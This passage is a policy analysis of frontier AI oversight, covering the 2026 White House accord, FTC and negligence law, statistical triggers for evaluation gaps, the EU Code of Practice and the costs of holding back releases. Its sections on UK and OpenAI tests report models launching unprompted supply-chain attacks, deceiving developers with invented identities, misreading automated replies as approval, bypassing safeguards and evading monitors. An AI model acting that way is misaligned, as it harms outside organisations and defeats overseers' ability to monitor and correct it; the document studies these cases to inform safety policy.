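The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a separate concern that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for funding. The federation also wants the government to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

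### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The one-page text sets out four layers of control but no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

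| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
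| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* gives the best defence of this arrangement. An outside auditor can find a weak process before anyone gets hurt, and companies can change their methods as they learn more. They can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, one of the signatories, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

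The December dates make the promises more concrete, but their content is still vague. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not adopt a single testing method or a common auditor. They promised "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether controls meet that standard. Sanger (2026) writes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development process. However, the wording quoted by The Western Journal provides for an "external auditor or evaluator", who could work entirely from outside the company.

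The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which carries a legal risk because they are competitors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns of antitrust concerns and says plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Legislation could remove that risk by permitting the companies to cooperate on safety. The accord leaves legislation for later, saying that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

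### How the Federal Trade Commission could act

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition is limited to particular technologies, so the FTC can apply both to AI without new legislation from Congress.

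The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, citing a person with knowledge of the inquiry, reports that the FTC will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems and plans to demand documents and seek testimony from executives. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, but Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* reports that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

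Deception law fits some evaluation gaps well. If a developer advertised a model as safe based on a test it knew had failed to predict real use, the FTC could treat the claim as misleading. Signed promises help the agency because it can compare what a company said with what it did. Consumer protection law applies less naturally to a break-in at another company, especially if the model was still in testing and nobody had bought it.

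Ferguson has compared AI to other tools. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The comparison works for a criminal who directs a model to steal data, and the June order also makes such cases a priority for prosecutors. It is less helpful in the Hugging Face case, where nobody had told the agents to attack. US computer-crime law generally requires intent, so prosecutors would struggle to use it against a developer that was merely careless.

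### Negligence and reasonable care

A person who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if its cost (*B*) is less than the probability of a loss without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of that loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

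Suppose a developer expects a 1% chance each year that its agents will do $100 million of damage to outsiders. The expected loss is $1 million, so if the monitoring that would prevent it costs $2 million, the developer can reasonably go without. If reports from real use then show that the chance is closer to 5%, the expected loss rises to $5 million. A developer that knows this and still doesn't pay for the monitoring will find its decision hard to defend in court.

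Negligence law therefore already contains something like a trigger, which depends on the size of the gap and the cost of fixing it, and legislators don't have to choose a test. This may be the best argument for relying on existing law, though courts rarely have such precise figures and apply the standard only after someone has been harmed.

A signed commitment could affect what courts consider reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States because courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice. In 1932, for example, Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court thought a careful owner would have supplied them.

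Someone injured by a model could cite the accord in a similar way. The signatories wrote that their controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so a signatory that skipped its audit would struggle to argue that the audit was unnecessary. A court might hold companies that never signed to the same standard. But the Cato Institute expects this to take time, since the argument would have to succeed in actual cases. The accord could also help a careless company, which might present a favourable report from a lenient auditor as proof of reasonable care.

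Liability law also has gaps. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should expand the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model's behaviour resembles seriously wrongful human conduct. This suggests that some people harmed by a chatbot may have no claim at present. The threat of damages also does little to deter developers from risking a disaster that would cost more than they could pay.

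Liability also depends on victims knowing that they were harmed and by whom. At least two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, and Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. These victims could use existing law only because the developers came forward, which is a reason to combine liability with a duty to report.

Scott Kupor, who defends the administration's approach, comes close to accepting this. Kupor is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created in October. He said developers must test products before release and notify the government when problems arise. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he also said existing product-liability law could hold developers accountable.

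### If a signatory misses a date

If one of the six companies has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the first consequence will probably be bad publicity, provided someone outside the company finds out. The accord sets no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review points out. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

The FTC could act if the company had misled its customers. A promise to "hire an auditor by 31 December" is specific enough that a breach would be clear, whereas a company that promised only to "aim" to hold a board meeting by a certain date could miss it and claim to have tried. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012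 privacy order, but developers can release several generations of AI models in seven years.

Ferguson would have an awkward role in any such case because he chairs the FTC and also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, whose mission includes keeping the United States ahead in AI. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Defenders can reply that Ferguson opened the inquiry anyway, and that he and Trump have both promised to strictly enforce existing law.

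The safety commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023 from many of the same companies give some idea of how long voluntary promises last. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes progress on security testing, but less on public reporting of what models could do. It was also unclear how much of the progress was due to the commitments. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the commitments, told Sanger that the people who drafted them had known that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough".

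### Who sees the audit

Under the accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Directors can order a fix, which is more than most outside evaluators can do. But the accord's published commitments don't require a company to show the report to the government or the public. The Belfer Center's researchers could count how often companies publicly responded to outside findings, but nobody could do this for reports that only the board sees.

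Kupor suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. According to MeriTalk, he said the government would not simply take the companies' word for it. The task force is still considering how this would work, and its report is due around the start of February 2027. A person suing a developer might also obtain an audit report through the courts, though the developer could argue that legal privilege protects it.

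### The federal testing centre

Independent verification would need a capable government tester. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which examined Fable 5's safeguards in June and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has some access to build on, since the government signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

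Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The two knew of the conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

A separate account supports this. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a 12 October report by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. According to that report, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The accounts differ on how formal the change is, but they come from people with different interests, so control is probably shifting towards the White House.

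Neither account shows that anyone has altered a test result. Critics fear that someone could, because the president's staff also want American AI companies to win. The centre's other problems are easier to establish. One director lost the job within days of being appointed in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In six months, METR alone raised commitments worth seven times the centre's annual funding.

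Defenders reply that a closer tie to the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House official cited by The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the officials who make decisions about AI. That is a sensible reason, since a warning is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. The administration could answer much of the criticism by letting the centre publish its results again, with only security-sensitive details removed.

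## What size of gap should trigger action

Whichever response a government or developer prefers, someone has to decide when a gap is large enough to act on. A developer that decides after seeing the results, with a product already on sale, has an incentive to call the gap small. Setting a trigger before anyone knows the results avoids this problem.

### The parts of a trigger

Anyone who writes a trigger has six choices to make. The table fills them in for an imaginary coding agent.

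| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour measured | The agent uses login details that its task did not give it |
| Predicted rate | 10 cases per million tasks, which the developer records before release |
| Observed rate | Confirmed cases per million tasks in the first 30 days |
| Severity | Any case in which the agent changes another organisation's systems counts as grave |
| Confidence required | The whole 95% interval for the observed rate lies above twice the prediction |
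| Action | The developer cuts the agent's network access within 48 hours and retests it |

The behaviour has to be defined specifically enough for two people to classify the same case the same way. The predicted rate has to describe ordinary use, which rules out many published scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports results on deliberately difficult prompts and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, gives a more usable figure.

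The observed failure rate can fall because monitors miss more failures, even if the model behaves no better. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to commit sabotage. A developer therefore has to test its monitors as well as its model.

### Forty failures where tests predicted ten

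Suppose a developer's tests predict 10 failures per million conversations, and its monitors find 40 in the first million. The best estimate is that the model fails four times as often as predicted, but another million conversations might by chance have produced 33 failures or 47. If failures occur independently, the 95% interval for a count of 40 is about 29 to 54, so the rate is probably between 2.9 and 5.4 times the prediction.

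If a trigger requires the whole interval to lie above a set multiple of the prediction, a trigger set at two times has fired but one set at three times has not, even though the best estimate is four times. More data could settle whether the rate is above three times the prediction. If the rate held steady, the developer would have 60 failures after 1.5 million conversations, and the lower end of the interval would rise to about 30.5 per million, just over three times the prediction. A service with ten million conversations a day would reach that number of conversations in under four hours, while one with 10,000 a day would need five months. Large developers can therefore require strong statistical evidence about common failures without waiting long for it.

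Failures are not always independent. If one user finds a trick and repeats it 25 times, the 40 failures are much weaker evidence about other users, so the developer should also count how many users were affected.

The calculation so far treats the prediction as exact, but the prediction has its own error. If it came from 10 failures in a million simulated conversations, its 95% interval is about 5 to 18 per million. Allowing for chance in both counts, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.97 to about 9. The low end is just below two, so the trigger set at two is not met.

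Chance may account for less than half of that error. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, so a fourfold gap could be an ordinary error for the best published method. A twofold threshold, with no allowance for chance, would have triggered action on five of the 20 behaviours they forecast for GPT-5.4. A fivefold threshold would have triggered action less often, but it would have missed the rise in emotional reliance, which was three times as common as forecast.

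A large gap also doesn't always mean a model is dangerous. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts 2.5 times as often as forecast, but only a fifth more often than GPT-5.2. Its rate of false claims about tools was within 5% of the forecast, but more than three times GPT-5.2's rate. A trigger based only on the gap would have fired for the made-up facts and missed the false claims.

The gap shows how inaccurate the tests were, so the natural first response is to find out what was wrong with them. Restricting the model is justified only if its failure rate is also too high to accept. A developer could set a separate limit on that rate and apply it even when the tests predicted the rate perfectly.

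### One grave event

Comparing predicted and observed counts works badly for events that have happened only once. Suppose a developer predicts that its agent will break into an outside company once in every 100 million tasks, and the first break-in happens within 10 million. The developer would have expected 0.1 break-ins by then, so even if the prediction was exactly right, there was nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

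The 95% interval for a count of one is about 0.025 to 5.6, or from a quarter of the expected number to 56 times that number. A trigger set at two would not fire, and the developer would have to wait for a second break-in. Often nobody has predicted the event, so there is no expected rate to compare with the observed one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of this kind in its own testing in 2026. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 began a supply-chain attack without being told to. Such an attack corrupts software that its victims trust and install. AISI partly blamed its own test design, but according to The Record it also said that the activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

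Severe events therefore need their own trigger, which a single confirmed event is enough to set off. The developer would publish a list of these events in advance and describe each by what the model does, since the full harm may take weeks to establish. OpenAI has a rule of this kind, under which it pauses after a serious security alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm may cause only a short interruption, so the developer can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a product.

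Severity also matters for failures that are common enough to count. In the first example, the model produces 30 more failures per million conversations than predicted, which is 300 extra failures a day at ten million conversations a day. If each one wastes a dollar of somebody's time, the unexpected harm is $300 a day. If each does $10,000 of damage, it is $3 million a day. The two cases call for very different responses, even though the ratio is four in both.

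### When most alarms are false

When hazardous releases are rare, even a fairly accurate trigger can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose that 5 of 100 releases have a hidden serious hazard, and a regulator's trigger stops four of them but also stops 10 of the 95 safe releases. Only four of the 14 stops, or about 30%, are justified.

The stops may still be worthwhile. If each stop costs *C* and stopping a hazardous release prevents harm *H*, the 14 stops cost 14*C* and prevent 4*H*, so they are worthwhile if *H* is more than 3.5 times *C*. At $20 million per stop, stopping a hazardous release would have to prevent more than $70 million of harm on average. The harm might well be that large for a model that could help someone shut down a hospital network, but probably not for one that sometimes invents references.

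A milder response can be better even when a stop would beat doing nothing. Suppose the regulator could instead limit access to the model, which costs $2 million and prevents 60% of the harm. In general, if *p* is the share of alarms that are justified, and the milder response costs *c* and prevents a fraction *f* of the harm:

- the milder response is worth its cost if *pfH* > *c*
- a full stop is better than the milder response if *p*(1 − *f*)*H* > *C* − *c*

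If *p* is 4/14, limiting access is worthwhile once the hazard could cause about $12 million of harm, and a full stop is better than limiting access only above about $158 million. At $100 million, limiting access would be worth about $15 million more than doing nothing, on average, and a full stop about $9 million more.

For a model with published weights, *f* is close to zero, so the choice is between stopping the release and doing nothing.

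A second test can also make a stop easier to justify. If a retest cleared eight of the 10 safe releases and none of the hazardous ones, four of the remaining six releases would be hazardous, and *H* would need to be only 1.5 times *C* to justify stopping them. The regulator could briefly hold all 14 releases for the retest, then impose the long stop only on those six. A real retest might also clear a hazardous model, particularly if it had the same weaknesses as the first test.

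The weakest part of this calculation is the share of frontier releases with a serious hidden hazard, which nobody knows. If the share were one in 100 and the trigger were just as accurate, only about 7% of stops would be justified, and *H* would have to be 14 times *C*. The developer loses the most from a stop, while outsiders may suffer most of the harm from a hazard. A developer that makes this calculation based on its own interests will therefore tend to let through hazards that a regulator would stop.

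### What the EU code compels

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) comes close to treating an evaluation gap as a trigger. Under Measure 7.6, developers that sign the code must update a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined".

The measure's examples of such grounds include a development that materially undermines the "external validity" of the evaluations, meaning how well their results apply outside the test, and a material change in what the model can do or how people use it. Another is a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model", so an incident involving an OpenAI model could oblige Anthropic to update one of its reports if its own model were similar enough.

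The duty goes beyond editing a document. Measure 1.2 requires a full reassessment whenever the conditions for an update are met:

1. The developer identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks again, without repeating work that is still sound.
2. It decides whether those risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that takes account of how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
3. If they are not, it adds safeguards and, as necessary, restricts, withdraws or recalls the model. It then assesses the risks again.
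4. It gives the AI Office the updated report, with an explanation of what changed and why, within five business days of confirming it.

The code therefore requires a developer to reassess its model, but to restrict it only if the developer concludes that the risk is unacceptable. It sets no threshold for how large a gap must be to count as material, and the developer does not have to limit the model until the reassessment is finished. The developer must update its report on the model within "a reasonable amount of time". If it is deliberately changing a model already on the market, it must complete the reassessment before making the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

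This wording works better for serious events than for error rates. A single near miss can require an update, even though the code does not generally require near misses to be reported separately. If a model made ordinary mistakes four times as often as forecast, that would usually fall outside the measure, which covers only systemic risks.

Two other parts of the code could make the duty more exact. Measure 7.2 requires developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which reviewers found missing from DeepMind's safety case. A developer could make one of these conditions numerical, such as a failure rate more than three times the forecast. The code's safety margin could also reflect past forecasting errors. If failure rates had been up to three times a developer's earlier forecasts, it could treat a new forecast of 10 per million as 30 per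 million before comparing it with its limit.

### Triggers in company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires more specific action than the code does, but the trigger is a model's capabilities. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity after the model built an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI also reports that the model combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

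At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even when only its own staff use the model. It encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all of the model's work with tools, and required alignment tests before internal use. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI began strengthening these controls when it thought Astra might reach the level, without waiting for proof. Acting on that possibility is sensible when the hazard is severe, particularly since the first response was to tighten security rather than cancel the model.

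Evaluators' forecasts about capabilities can also fail abruptly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

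A dozen runs are enough to detect a change this large. A model with a 78% chance of success would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in that test is probably higher. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on the result: the models had no safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. A missed forecast like this is a good reason to redo risk assessments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

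| | EU code's duty to update | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The justification for accepting a risk no longer seems to hold | The model can attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary |
| Role of an evaluation gap | Can be grounds for an update, but at no stated size | None | None |
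| Confidence required | "Reasonable grounds" | OpenAI acted when it thought the model might qualify | Staff have to show that the alert is false |
| Action | Full reassessment and an updated report | Stronger safeguards, including for internal use | Pause the activity |
| Who decides | The developer, though the AI Office can investigate | OpenAI | OpenAI |

None of these rules specifies what a developer must do when a failure is four times as common as forecast. OpenAI has published forecasts that would make such a rule possible. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, so a developer can hold back a release on this kind of evidence even without a numerical trigger.

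### The UK finding on GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to apply a trigger to real results. AISI tested the model before its public release, in a simulation with the filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

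Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission before attacking, Astra often did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's, but whether that is enough to meet a threshold of two or three depends on the number of runs. With 48 runs of each model, for example, these percentages would correspond to 14 attacks for Astra and three for Sol, and the 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.4 to 15. That would be good evidence that Astra's underlying rate is higher than Sol's, but not that it is at least twice as high.

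A trigger based on an evaluation gap also needs a rate from real use, but both of these rates come from a simulation. AISI said the main limitation of its results was that the model was aware of the simulation, but thought the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. To predict a rate among customers, someone would also have to estimate how often customers put an agent in a similar position, and how often OpenAI's safeguards would fail to block the behaviour.

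By contrast, OpenAI's own simulation replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's cases included using a service's login details to read Slack messages and changing a script to get round a safeguard on a live system. Some of the drop might come from weaker monitoring, since Astra reveals less in its written reasoning.

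Both results can be right, because OpenAI looked at ordinary coding work, while AISI built a situation in which an attack would help the model finish a security task. A trigger based on OpenAI's result would have shown an improvement, while one based on AISI's would have raised an alarm. The rate also depends on how misconduct is defined. In an earlier set of cyber tests, AISI counted any attempt to complete a task through a prohibited or out-of-scope action as misconduct. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in those tests.

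Astra may also have completed more attacks partly because it was better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy challenges in one test suite rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. A trigger should count attempts separately from successes, because more attempts suggest a greater tendency to break the rules, while more successes from the same number of attempts suggest greater skill.

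A severity trigger that covered simulated attacks would have fired for Astra, but also for Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. It is less certain whether the EU code would have triggered action. AISI's finding casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. But OpenAI could reply that the finding does not materially undermine its case for release, which also relies on the filters that were off during the test.

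The uncertainty favours a milder response than a recall. OpenAI could repeat AISI's test on the product as customers use it, publish the result, and make its agents wait for a person's explicit answer before acting outside their task. If attacks still got through with the safeguards on, the case for restricting the model would be much stronger. AISI published its finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so a trigger meant to affect a release would need a pre-launch deadline for outside results.

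### Whether triggers reward developers for not measuring

The developer collects most of the numbers that these triggers depend on. Suppose that monitoring a behaviour has a 10% chance of setting off a restriction that costs $20 million. A developer that doesn't monitor it saves an expected $2 million plus the cost of the monitoring. A developer could also define failures narrowly or predict more failures than it expects. If the developer in the first example had predicted 50 failures per million, the 40 that occurred would have been fewer than predicted.

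Regulators can weaken this incentive by making measurement compulsory. The *Code of Practice* already requires developers to monitor their models after release, including inside their own products, but it lets them choose the methods. A stricter rule would name the behaviours to measure and apply the restriction whenever a figure is missing. A developer that failed to monitor would then be certain to face the $20 million restriction, instead of having a 10% chance of it. A separate limit on the failure rate itself would prevent developers from making 40 failures acceptable by predicting 50.

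An outside auditor can check the developer's figures by sampling conversations, but reading a small sample is not enough. At 40 failures per million conversations, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would most likely find none. The auditor would have to run an automated grader over millions of conversations, or plant known failures and see how many the developer's monitors catch.

The code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning. Models that are similarly safe to one already assessed are exempt. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. This access lets outsiders test what a model can be made to do, but they would need users' conversations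 to measure how often it fails in practice.

The other remedy is to protect developers that report their own gaps. Limited-use protection would stop regulators from basing a penalty on what a company had reported, but they could still restrict the model. They should keep that power, because a hazard is just as dangerous when the developer finds it first. If no grave event has occurred, regulators can still keep their first response to a self-reported gap light. The developer might have to explain the error, correct the forecast and retest the model, and face a restriction only if the failure rate was too high or the retest went badly. If each of OpenAI's five large misses for GPT-5.4 had automatically taken the model off the market, the company would have had a strong reason to stop publishing forecasts.

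## What delay costs and whether competitors undo it

Whether a trigger is worth having depends partly on what a stop costs, which the earlier examples assumed to be $20 million. Opponents of restrictions think the real cost is high, because a developer that holds back a model loses ground to less careful rivals and users go without the model's benefits. Supporters reply that a delay of a few weeks does little damage and can prevent irreversible harm. Which side is right depends largely on how soon a competitor would offer a similar model anyway.

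### The costs of waiting

The developer's own loss is mostly revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026. Customers would keep paying for existing models during a 30-day hold on a new one, so only part of that month's $5.3 billion in revenue would be at risk. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, the hold would cost about $270 million. Losing 1% of the company's business to a rival for a year would cost $650 million.

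Both percentages are hypothetical, but they suggest that a developer should worry most about customers who leave and don't return. Those customers have alternatives. Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Delay may deprive security teams of a useful tool. When the US government suspended Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic's cyber defence partners went without it for at least two weeks. Commercial models also refused to help Hugging Face during the July attack, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks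 this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Attackers can already do a lot with open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Holding back a stronger closed model would not prevent this, and might deprive defenders of help. A developer could avoid much of that loss by giving vetted defenders access during the hold.

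Delaying a release may also keep users on an older model that behaves worse. The effect can be mixed. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.4, each extra day on GPT-5.2 would have meant about 910 more replies that helped with violence and about 14,180 fewer false claims about tools, at the failure rates OpenAI measured and ten million replies a day. A developer deciding whether to delay a release therefore has to compare the new model with the one people would use in the meantime, and weigh how serious each fault is.

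### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It combined scores from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

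That test favours open models. Epoch resampled its data many times and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and developers of closed models do not always release their best ones.

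AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind.

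AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it had few of them, and the networks had no active defenders. It did not tune the open models for best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

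Later tests suggest that open models have not closed that gap. CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by six to seven months in hacking ability.

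These estimates don't cover the gap between closed competitors, which is much smaller. In Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, scored 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released two weeks later, scored 156.1. The difference is well within the margin of error. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.4 back, customers could have bought a comparable model from Google the same day.

### What 30 days can buy

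| Estimated open-weight lag | Lead left after a 30-day hold | Part of a year-long hold after open models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's main estimate; AISI's short tasks) | About 3 months | 8 months |
| 6 months (Epoch AI's stricter test) | About 5 months | 6 months |
| 7 months (AISI's simulated attack) | About 6 months | 5 months |

After a 30-day hold, a leading developer could still release its model months before anyone could download an equivalent. During a year-long hold, anyone could run a comparable model without safeguards for five to eight months. A hold that long would need every leading developer to join, including those that publish their weights. The table assumes that open-weight developers keep up their pace, but withholding a closed model would slow any that train on closed models' outputs.

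A month is long enough for some useful work. With a 30-day hold on GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI could have received AISI's finding about simulated supply-chain attacks before customers had the model. Other questions take longer to answer. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models help people with dangerous biology, but Anthropic (2026) says the results remain ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

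If nobody uses a month-long hold to fix the model or strengthen outside defences, the hold mostly postpones the harm by a month. AISI regards the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. A hold that also shuts out defenders would shorten that preparation time.

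Repeated pauses in training can also add up to a longer delay than repeated holds on release. A developer that tests each finished model for 30 days while training the next one releases each model about a month late. If it instead stopped all training for 30 days four times a year, it would lose four months of work each year, as much as the entire lead over open models that Epoch estimates.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

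Competition has already led Anthropic to weaken a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

The commitment had an exception, though many people had understood it as unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the think tank GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The original 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

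Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

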